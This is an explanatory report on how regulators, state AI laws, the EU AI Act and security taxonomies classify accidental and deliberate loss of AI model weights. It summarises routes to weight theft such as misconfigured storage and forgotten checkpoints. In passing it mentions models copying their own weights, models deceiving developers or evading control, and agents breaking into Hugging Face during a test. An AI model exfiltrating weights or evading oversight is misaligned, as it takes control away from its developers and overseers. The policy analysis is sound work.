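# Accidental and deliberate loss of AI model weights: how incident reports classify them

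## What are model weights, and in what senses can they be lost?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A large model has billions or trillions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. Some developers publish those files, which makes the model "open-weight". Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the files of their main models on guarded servers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs.

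When weights leave a developer's control, reports to regulators, security teams and public databases usually call the event a "leak" or a "theft", and "accidental" or "deliberate", but these words classify cases badly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press accounts of leaks at Meta and at the French company Mistral AI. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the number of confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights at zero as of December 2025. Both counts can be right only if those leaks were not thefts, which depends on who did what and with what intention.

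### The file and its copies

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers. Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, gives the rule: multiply the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) by the bits that each one takes up, and divide by eight to get bytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from China, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, so the sum runs:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

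The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* when the weights came out in July. The extra tenth or so is probably scaling factors and parts that Moonshot AI stores at higher precision.

RAND treated the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. But if nobody is monitoring the network, size is not much of an obstacle, since 1.56 terabytes fits on a portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

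There is usually more than one file. During training, the developer's cluster saves checkpoints, snapshots from which an interrupted run can resume. A checkpoint contains the weights, so anyone who copies it has copied them. Lockwood puts its size at roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because it also holds the rest of the training state. At that rate, a checkpoint of a model as large as Kimi K3 would take about 45 terabytes, nearly thirty times the size of the published file.

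More copies sit on the machines that perform inference, the running of a finished model for its users. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of such machines, training tends to run on uniform, tightly controlled clusters, while inference spreads the same stable file over many different kinds of installation. Business partners hold copies too. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it did not distribute unreleased weights outside the company except to Microsoft. Even under that narrow policy, the weights' safety depended on the security of both companies. RAND's list of places to protect includes training, research, internal use, the public API and "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Backups add further copies. An incident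 therefore concerns a particular copy, and the developer may have to find out which one.

A stray copy is serious because a model costs far more to make than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

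Kimi K3 is a recent example of how little besides the weights is needed to run a model. When Willison wrote about its release, the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering it from seven providers. Those providers had Moonshot AI's code and documentation, which a thief of a closed model might lack, so the thief's task could be somewhat harder. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research ideas, also concludes that whoever has the weights file can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research of their own. A stolen training method, by contrast, is worth little to a thief without the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

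The developer's safeguards do not reliably work once someone else holds the weights. Account bans and usage monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is part of the weights, but the new holder can train it away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute the result at scale. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people hold the weights (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

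### Three kinds of loss

Copying model weights leaves the original where it was, so "loss" can mean at least three things.

The simplest sense is loss of the file. Somebody or something deletes the weights, and the developer can no longer run the model unless another copy survives. Having to pay for the training again could ruin the company, but no outsider gains anything from the deletion.

Loss of secrecy means that people without permission learn the weights' values. The loss can be partial. RAND mentions researchers who used ordinary API access to work out the embedding matrices (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) of several OpenAI models. This exposed part of each model, but nobody could have run the model from that part alone.

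Loss of exclusive control means that someone unauthorised holds, or may hold, a copy of the weights, whether or not the developer still has its own. Secrecy is usually lost at the same time, but an intruder who copies an encrypted file cannot read it without the key. If the key later leaks, secrecy is lost too, perhaps months after the copying that a report would describe.

Exclusive control is also the hardest of the three to restore. A backup can replace deleted weights, but nothing comparable restores exclusive control once other people have copies. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, explains in its account of open-weight models that the developer cannot rescind access or see what users do, and that people who have already downloaded the files can pass them on by other means even if a hosting site takes them down. NTIA was writing about intentional releases,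 but its reasoning applies equally to stolen weights because it depends on how files can be copied and shared.

RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, and excluded the availability of a model (whether its owner can still use it) and its integrity (whether someone has tampered with it). That scope is sensible for a study of theft, but people filing incident reports can't limit them in the same way, because they may know only that something has gone wrong with the weights.

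### Who acted, whether they meant to, and what followed

People use "accidental" and "deliberate" to answer three separate questions: who acted, whether that person meant to do what they did, and what resulted.

In one of RAND's cases, from 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft meant to share some data, but the access token it used, a kind of digital pass, opened more of its storage than intended. "Accident" is a fair description of that mistake. Whether a stranger then downloaded anything is a separate question, and any such download would have been deliberate.

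Four invented events make the differences easier to hold on to, and they recur in later sections.

| Event | Who acted | Did they mean to? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. An intruder copies the weights | An outsider | Yes | The intruder has a copy, and so does the developer |
| B. An employee publishes the weights by mistake | An authorised insider | Not to release the weights | Anyone may have a copy |
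| C. A storage folder with the weights in it stays public for nine days, and the logs are incomplete | Whoever set the permissions, and possibly a downloader | Unknown | Unknown |
| D. A deletion destroys the only copy | Whoever, or whatever, deleted it | Not stated | The developer has no model, and nobody else gains one |

Event A is a theft and Event B is an accidental release. In both cases, the developer loses exclusive control of the weights. The accidental release may well do more damage, because a thief might keep the copy private, while anyone can use a public link.

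Event C is an exposure because unauthorised people could reach the weights, but there is no proof that anyone copied them. Nine days is long enough to download a file the size of Kimi K3 at about 16 megabits per second, a speed many home connections can manage. The developer could use complete logs to determine whether a download took place. If the logs have gaps, the absence of a recorded download is only weak evidence that none occurred, and a report has to leave both intention and outcome open.

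Event D is the most complete loss in the everyday sense and the least dangerous to the public. It could result from sabotage, a typing error or a faulty clean-up script, but in each case the weights stay secret. A form with a single box marked "loss of weights" would group it with Event A. The wording of the laws that require such reports varies from state to state, and so do the results. The actor may not even be a person, since a model might in principle copy its own weights, a case with its own difficulties.

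### Accidents as a route to theft

Events B and C can also turn into something very like Event A. RAND's 2024 report still has the fullest public list of ways to steal weights, though its feasibility scores for each attack describe conditions in that year. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, searched the literature, and identified 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

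Much of RAND's list consists of methods one would expect from thieves and spies, such as bribery, extortion, exploiting unpatched software, and even military takeover. But one category, which RAND calls bypassing the primary security system altogether, starts from the defender's own errors. It includes incorrect configuration, such as a database left open, and less secure extra copies of the data, such as backups that the security team does not know about, checkpoints left over from training, and a "temporary" copy that a researcher made and forgot. Elsewhere, the list includes passwords and keys that employees carelessly expose.

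In the supporting cases, a mistake came before a deliberate act. In 2017 attackers broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases that a common misconfiguration had left without a password, and held them to ransom. Uber kept backups of user data in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million people on a laptop, which a thief then took.

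None of these cases involved model weights, and the catalogue lists ways theft can happen but not how often each occurs. RAND does report that more than 11 percent of over 20,000 publicly recorded US data breaches included an unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. Such disclosures are therefore common, but the figure does not show how many of them a thief went on to use. The claim that accidents often make theft possible is well supported for data in general, but for weights it rests on analogy. The analogy seems good, since weights are stored in the same kinds of systems under the same kinds of permission. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both misconfiguration and less secure copies in their 2026 list of 44 attack vectors, and add that a real attack typically chains several together.

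A developer that discovers the public folder in Event C may truthfully report a configuration error on an incident form. If the weights later turn up for sale, the incident also includes a theft, and the first report was true but incomplete.

### What an incident report is for

How much of this a report needs to include depends on what people will use the report for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the purposes of incident reports, and the information needed for each, among the field's unsettled questions. Four purposes come up repeatedly.

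Response is the most urgent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting systems can reveal unexpected risks early enough to reduce the harm. For the public folder, reducing the harm means closing the folder, changing the keys, looking for copies and telling whoever might have to deal with a misused model. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines that vary with severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Within 24 hours, the developer will probably know that the folder was open but not whether anyone copied the weights.

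Warning others requires different facts. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares AI with aviation, where a shared record of failures helps designers avoid repeating them. Another developer using the same storage provider needs to know which setting was wrong. People outside the company have little use for the name and motives of the person who chose it.

For statistics, consistency matters more than speed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends standardised disclosure and a common taxonomy so that reports from different places can be combined. If one company files the public folder under "accident", another files it under "breach" and a third doesn't file it at all, the totals will mostly reflect how companies file reports.

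Intention matters most for enforcement, because a prosecutor or regulator has to decide whether anyone did wrong and how badly. But enforcement can also work against the other three purposes. The employee in Event B is the first to know that the weights are public and has the most to fear from saying so. American aviation has faced the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how aviation reporting systems grant limited immunity from enforcement so that people will report safety problems they might otherwise keep to themselves.

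## Which losses of weights do AI laws require developers to report?

Since 2024, American state legislators have used two tests for when a developer must report lost weights. The first bills required a report if the loss had raised the risk of a disaster. The wording that replaced them requires one only if the loss has killed or injured someone. The European Union has a general duty to report serious incidents and a voluntary code that explicitly mentions the exfiltration of weights.

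### Accident and theft in one clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways, including "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or a comparably grave harm.

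The clause names theft and accident separately, but the reporting duty was otherwise the same for both. *SB 1047* gave the developer 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General, whether a thief had copied the weights or an employee had published them by mistake. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or when it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. A June 2024 draft had the same list and deadline, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but sent the reports to a planned Frontier Model Division. A practical advantage of treating theft and accident alike is that the developer does not have to establish within three days whether the employee published the file on purpose.

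SB 1047 also covered copies of a model. It required the developer to report incidents affecting any "derivative" it controlled, and derivatives included unmodified copies. An incident affecting a forgotten backup on the developer's own servers would therefore count, but it is less clear whether one affecting a copy held by a business partner would.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quoted part of his veto message the following July. In that excerpt, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. The excerpt does not mention incident reports.

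New York's legislature reused the clause in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, which lists the same six kinds of weight loss in the same order (AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025)). To be reportable, an event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which now meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The developer again had 72 hours, but now had to inform both the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division. The report had to contain the date, the reasons the event qualified, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

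Under this test, a developer would not always have to report a theft. If an intruder copied a closed model no more capable than Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, the developer could argue that the risk of critical harm had barely changed. That would be much harder to argue if the model were better than any public one at breaking into computer systems. Intent matters here only as evidence of risk. A developer might reasonably worry more about a foreign intelligence service than about a curious employee, but it might worry even more about a public link to the weights, because both of them could use it.

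The public storage folder (Event C) is harder to classify. "Unauthorized access" implies that somebody got in, and an open folder with incomplete logs proves only that somebody could have. But both SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text separately listed the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Leaving weights open to the public for nine days looks like such a failure. A developer could therefore have had to report an exposure even without evidence of a download, if the exposure demonstrably raised the risk.

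### How injury became a condition

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, changed this wording in two stages. By July 2025, the six kinds of loss had become "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This version dropped inadvertent release and the words "theft" and "escape". It didn't require any harm or increase in risk, so a developer would have had to report the intruder's copy (Event A) within 15 days even if the intruder never used it.

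Legislators added the injury condition in September. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made since the committee's last vote "to address opposition concerns". One change limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The weights clause now ended with "that results in death or bodily injury". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions because the amendments were so recent.

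The legislators could have narrowed the weights clause less. In the same bill, they limited the clause on models that deceive their developers to cases of "materially increased catastrophic risk", a test close to the one in SB 1047. If they had added the same test to the weights clause, developers would still have had to report a theft of dangerous weights even if no one had yet been hurt.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York soon adopted much of its text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to veto the RAISE Act or to replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised, and she signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amending bill, the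 New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but keeps the 72-hour deadline. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. In all three states, then, a developer can lose exclusive control of its best model without having to report the loss under the weights clause.

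### What developers must report now, and when

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In New York, developers will report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), will give them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe one has.

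Both states ask for the same four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

A developer can complete this form without stating whether the loss was deliberate, which copy was involved, or whether anyone still has the weights. If it learns more later, it may file an amended report, but neither state requires it to. The reports are less useful as warnings to other companies because the "short and plain statement" might not cover how the weights got out.

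The length of a reporting deadline matters less than when it starts. Suppose a developer discovers on 10 March that an intruder has copied a model's weights, and learns on 10 September that someone has used the copy in an attack that injured people. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 would have required a report by 13 March if the theft met the risk test. The amended act requires one by 13 September and SB 53 by 25 September, both more than six months after the developer discovered the theft.

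Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting "a critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Stolen weights do not amount to a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. Read literally, the deadline can therefore speed up a report after a first injury when more are likely to follow, but it does not require a report before anyone is hurt.

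The developer also has to connect the injury to the stolen copy, which could be very difficult when it cannot monitor that copy. Police investigating an attack might learn that the attackers used an AI model, but not whose model it was or how the attackers got it. A careful thief could therefore cause injuries that never lead to a report.

Large financial losses do not necessarily make a loss of weights reportable. Another category of critical safety incident covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage. But the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a gang stole a model and directed it themselves in a ransomware campaign, the incident might cause $2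 billion of damage, injure nobody, and still fall outside every category.

A smaller gap concerns checkpoints. AGORA's text defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a checkpoint stolen halfway through training may not yet be a frontier model, even though the company training it is already a frontier developer. A regulator might not accept that argument.

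Dropping "inadvertent release" also makes it unclear whether the clause covers Event B. "Unauthorized access" does not describe the employee's actions, because the employee was allowed to handle the weights. It might describe strangers' downloads of the file, but they used a public link. "Exfiltration" could cover the upload, since security specialists often use the word for any unauthorized transfer, but neither state's law defines it. If someone was later injured, a developer could argue that the clause did not apply. I expect a regulator would resist this argument, but it would not have been available under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act.

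There is no public record yet of how often these questions have come up. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will not publish anonymised annual summaries until January 2027. New York's summaries begin a year later. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions in SB 53 each year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". "Critical safety incident" is not among them, so the review will not necessarily reconsider the injury condition. New York's office, by contrast, must include any recommended updates to the act in its annual report.

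Both states can let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports. The state's penalties for failing to report are now up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. They apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

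### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this class, a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than the American weights clause, but it still requires harm. Article 55 separately requires companies to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not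 require them to report every breach.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. The code's chapter on safety and security sets the following deadlines for a first report:

| What happened | Deadline after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
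|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The code requires much more information than the American forms. A company has to describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and its own response, and analyse the root cause. It would be difficult to do this for a weights incident without saying whether somebody took the file or the company released it by mistake.

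It is not entirely clear whether a developer must report a theft that has harmed nobody. On a narrow reading, the code's five-day deadline applies only to incidents that already meet the Act's definition, because a voluntary code cannot amend the Act. The theft must then have led to one of the listed harms. On a wider reading, the company should report a serious breach even if none of those harms has followed. This makes better sense of the deadlines, because it would be strange to allow five days for a theft and ten for a death if the theft counted only once somebody had died. An intermediate argument is that stealing weights is itself serious harm to the developer's property. I find the wider reading more natural, but a company that didn't want to report a theft could argue for the narrow one.

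If the wider reading is right, a Californian company that signed the code would have to report a theft to the EU within five days but might never have to report it to California. Arnold and Llerena expect the AI Office to receive information that American authorities could use. They point out that the Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

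### The four events under each set of rules

The table assumes that the model is large enough to be covered and that nobody outside the company has suffered any harm so far.

| Event | SB 1047 and RAISE as passed in 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act alone | EU code, on the wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. An intruder copies the weights | Yes, as theft, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | No | Probably not, unless the theft counts as serious harm to property | Yes, within 5 days |
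| B. An employee publishes the weights by mistake | Yes, as inadvertent release, on the same condition | No | Probably not | Probably, if a mistaken release counts as a cybersecurity breach |
| C. A folder with the weights stays public for nine days | Perhaps, as a critical failure of controls | No | No | Unclear without evidence of a download |
| D. A deletion destroys the only copy | Almost certainly not | No | Probably not | Only if the deletion was part of a serious breach |

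The third column changes if someone is injured. Event A becomes reportable once the developer can trace the injury to the stolen copy. Event B probably does too, subject to the argument about "unauthorized access". Event C would become reportable only if the developer showed, or at least accepted, that the copy came from its folder.

Event D has the oddest result. Suppose a hospital depends on the model and a patient dies when it stops working. If an intruder deleted the weights, this was unauthorised access that resulted in death, and the developer has to report it. If an engineer with full permissions caused the same death by deleting them through a typing error, the weights clause probably does not apply. None of the three state laws mentions intention in this clause, but the word "unauthorized" partly separates deliberate losses from accidental ones, because intruders usually lack permission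 and employees who make mistakes usually have it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also used the word, but they listed inadvertent release beside it. The current laws therefore treat accident and theft less equally than the bills they replaced, even though they no longer name either.

### Should a theft count before anyone is hurt?

Arnold and Llerena argue that "at the very least" developers should have to report model theft and loss of control without waiting for harm. They wrote in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and most of their article concerns incidents of that kind.

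Their main argument is that if developers report only disasters, governments learn little that they would not have learned from the news. I think this is slightly too strong for the weights clause, which covers a single injury as well as a massacre. The police might know about the injury but not that a stolen model contributed to it, so a late report could still tell them something, though too late for much of the response. A warning would be most useful between the theft and the first injury, when the developer and the thief may be the only people who know about the theft.

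Arnold and Llerena also object to making developers prove complicated facts before they report, since the purpose of reporting is to reveal those facts. They argue that a broad trigger is reasonable when the report is so short. A legislature could reserve narrower triggers for disclosures that require more work.

California's legislative findings lend them some support. The legislature declared in the opening section of SB 53 that timely reporting helps the government respond when new capabilities "may pose a threat to the public", and a threat normally comes before the injury.

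The July 2025 draft of SB 53 shows one advantage of the narrower trigger. The draft counted any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, however minor. A contractor who opened the wrong directory and copied nothing would have caused one. This could happen often at a company with many copies of its weights and thousands of employees, and the state office would have to look for thefts among many reports of permission errors.

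The risk test in SB 1047 would have filtered out most of these cases, but developers would have had to decide quickly whether a theft provided "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, and could have been fined for getting it wrong. Cautious companies would have reported too much, and less cautious ones would have found reasons to report nothing. An injury is easier to recognise than an increase in risk, at least once somebody has linked the injury to the model.

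Reports can also be dangerous, because a file describing how intruders reached a developer's weights would interest other intruders, especially if the developer had not yet fixed the weakness. Both states therefore restrict access to the reports. A developer that has to report whatever it finds may also look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena share a similar concern about risk assessments, and recommend minimum requirements so that companies cannot avoid a report by skipping the assessment. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and asking for only a brief notice while a company is still dealing with an incident.

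These are decent arguments against reporting every open directory, but much weaker ones against reporting a confirmed theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no thefts had been publicly confirmed, and unless there are a huge number of undisclosed ones, developers could fill in a four-item form for each with very little work. A confirmed theft also doesn't require a delicate judgement about risk. A legislature could require a report whenever someone unauthorised has copied a frontier model's weights, and use a risk test for less certain cases.

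Event C would still be difficult under such a rule. If companies had to report only confirmed copying unconditionally, a company with good logs would sometimes have to report a theft that a company with bad logs could describe as an exposure.

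## How do security and AI incident databases record whether a loss was intended?

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is an established scheme for classifying security incidents, including stolen and mislaid data. Verizon uses it for its annual data breach reports. VERIS records what people did separately from why they did it, and its categories suit lost weights fairly well. AI incident databases suit them less well because most collect harms in which an AI system played a part, and a stolen model may not have harmed anyone yet.

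### Actions and motives in VERIS

A VERIS record has four main parts: the actor, the action, the asset (a server, for example) and the attribute, which is the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. There are seven categories of action. Malware, social (tricking or intimidating people) and environmental (floods, power failures and so on) matter less here. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines the other four roughly as follows:

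- Hacking is an intentional attempt to reach or harm data without permission by getting past a technical safeguard.
- Misuse is a trusted person's use of access or equipment in a way the organisation did not intend, with or without malice.
- Physical actions are deliberate and involve proximity, possession or force. They include theft.
- Error covers mistakes, omissions and malfunctions.

The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* gives the same seven categories to the Australian state's agencies.

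The choice of action category therefore usually shows whether someone acted on purpose. The categories also define "theft" and "loss" more narrowly than most readers would expect. Theft means physically taking something such as a laptop or a disk, and loss means misplacing it, for example by leaving a laptop on a train. *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity*, a Becker's Hospital Review account of hospital breaches, notes that Verizon counts loss as an error. An intruder copying weights over a network (Event A) counts as hacking, so a search of VERIS records for stolen weights under "theft" would miss the case.

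VERIS records motive in its own field. Its *Actor Variables* page lists options including espionage, financial gain, grudge, ideology, fear, fun and convenience. An analyst can choose several, and can choose different ones for each actor. "Not applicable" is for unintentional actions, and "unknown" means that the person's reason for acting isn't known. VERIS has no motive value for cases where it is unclear whether the person acted on purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, has a group for undetermined intent in its nuclear incident database.

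The "convenience" motive in VERIS is useful for classifying incidents that are neither accidents nor thefts. Suppose a researcher copies weights to her home computer, against company policy, because she wants to work over the weekend. She meant to copy the file but not to leak it. Under VERIS, this would be misuse with convenience as the motive. It would not be an error, because the VERIS definition of error excludes anything a person does intentionally "or by default" that later turns out to be unwise.

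That exclusion makes the public storage folder (Event C) hard to classify. If an engineer chose the wrong setting, the exposure was an error. If public access was on by default and nobody changed it, one analyst could argue that the exposure was not an error. Another could reply that failing to change the setting was an omission, which the definition includes.

The most natural coding of the four events is as follows.

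| Event | Actor | Action | Motive | Attribute | Breach, by Verizon's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. An intruder copies the weights | External | Hacking | Whatever the evidence supports, or unknown | Confidentiality | Yes |
| B. An employee publishes the weights by mistake | Internal | Error | Not applicable | Confidentiality | Yes, once an outsider is known to have them |
| C. A folder with the weights stays public for nine days | Internal, on the evidence so far | Probably error | Not applicable, if it was an error | Confidentiality, if anyone got in | No |
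| D. A deletion destroys the only copy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Availability | No |

The last column depends on how Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) distinguishes incidents from breaches. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. A breach is an incident with "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" to someone unauthorised. The classification of Event C would therefore depend on how good the company's logs were, as it would under a reporting law limited to confirmed copying.

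The coding of Event C changes if someone is found to have downloaded the weights. VERIS does not count an insider as a threat actor if her only part was a contributory error that somebody else exploited, so an outsider replaces the engineer in the actor field. The researcher with the home computer would stay in the record alongside whoever broke into it, because she violated a policy. This makes sense for counting attackers, but a developer who wants to know how often open folders lead to theft would want the engineer's mistake to remain visible.

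It is also unclear whether the download counts as hacking. The definition fits poorly because there was no safeguard to get past. But VERIS lists exploiting a misconfiguration as a variety of hacking, and most analysts would probably choose that.

### One incident, several actions

An analyst can record every action in an incident. The full edition of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) reports hacking in 64 percent of breaches, malware in 63 percent and social attacks in 21 percent. These figures add up to well over 100 percent because an attacker often combines several of these actions in one breach.

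An ordinary VERIS record does not show the order of events in an incident. According to VERIS guidance, the codes represent associations within an incident, so a record that lists an external actor and a malware action does not prove that the external actor installed the malware. A record of lost weights might list an insider, an outsider, an error and a hack. The insider may have left a folder open, which the outsider then exploited. Or the outsider may have broken in first, and the insider may then have put the files somewhere public while moving them to safety. Other developers would draw quite different lessons from these two cases.

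Verizon has tried to fix this. The VERIS project's notes to version 1.3.2 listed sequencing as the main new feature being considered for version 2.0. Verizon's *2019 DBIR* then described a recent change that let analysts record an actor, action, asset and attribute for each step, and mark any of them as unknown. This would be the best way to record Event C. The first step would be an engineer's error, and the second would have an unknown actor and action. If investigators later found a downloader, they could fill in the second step without erasing the first.

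Verizon warned that many records lacked the detail needed to trace the steps in an incident. In the records that had it, errors and misuse tended to compromise confidentiality in very few steps, and no error appeared in the middle of a chain. Neither result is surprising, since an attacker does not need to work through a network to reach files in a public folder.

### How the categories affect the totals

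Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, and sorts them into groups of similar incidents called patterns. Miscellaneous errors fell from 25 percent of breaches in the 2024 report to 12 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2026. Over the same three reports, privilege misuse fell from 8 percent to 7 percent and then 3 percent.

These figures are shares of all breaches, so the threefold drop may partly reflect growth in other kinds of breach rather than more careful employees. Ransomware, for example, appeared in 48 percent of breaches in 2026, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Eight percent of 22,000 is still about 1,800 breaches. The shares also depend partly on who contributes data, because Verizon draws on almost a hundred contributors, whose cases it translates into VERIS.

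Verizon found insiders involved in 12 percent of breaches, a figure that includes unintentional errors. The error pattern was more than twice as large as the misuse pattern, so most of these insiders had probably made a mistake. A report that identifies the actor as an employee therefore gives little evidence of intent.

Motive is harder to establish than action. Verizon's chart of motives covers 18,175 breaches, about 4,400 fewer than its chart of actions. Some of the breaches missing from the motive chart are probably errors, which have no motive, and in others the investigators presumably did not know the motive. Motive could be even harder to establish for lost weights, because intelligence services, the most worrying thieves, are also the most likely to hide their identity and aims.

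### How privacy laws count the same events

Privacy regulators treat intent in two different ways. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If the files in the four events held personal data, the intruder's copy, the employee's mistaken publication and the deletion would all fit this definition, but whether the public folder fits would be debatable.

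In the United States, organisations covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) report breaches of health data to the Department of Health and Human Services. On the department's form, they choose a type of breach: hacking or another IT incident, theft, loss, improper disposal, or unauthorised access or disclosure.

Under the European definition, the number of breaches doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about intent, so it stays the same if an apparent mistake turns out to be sabotage. But the regulator cannot tell whether attacks or mistakes have increased unless it also asks about the cause.

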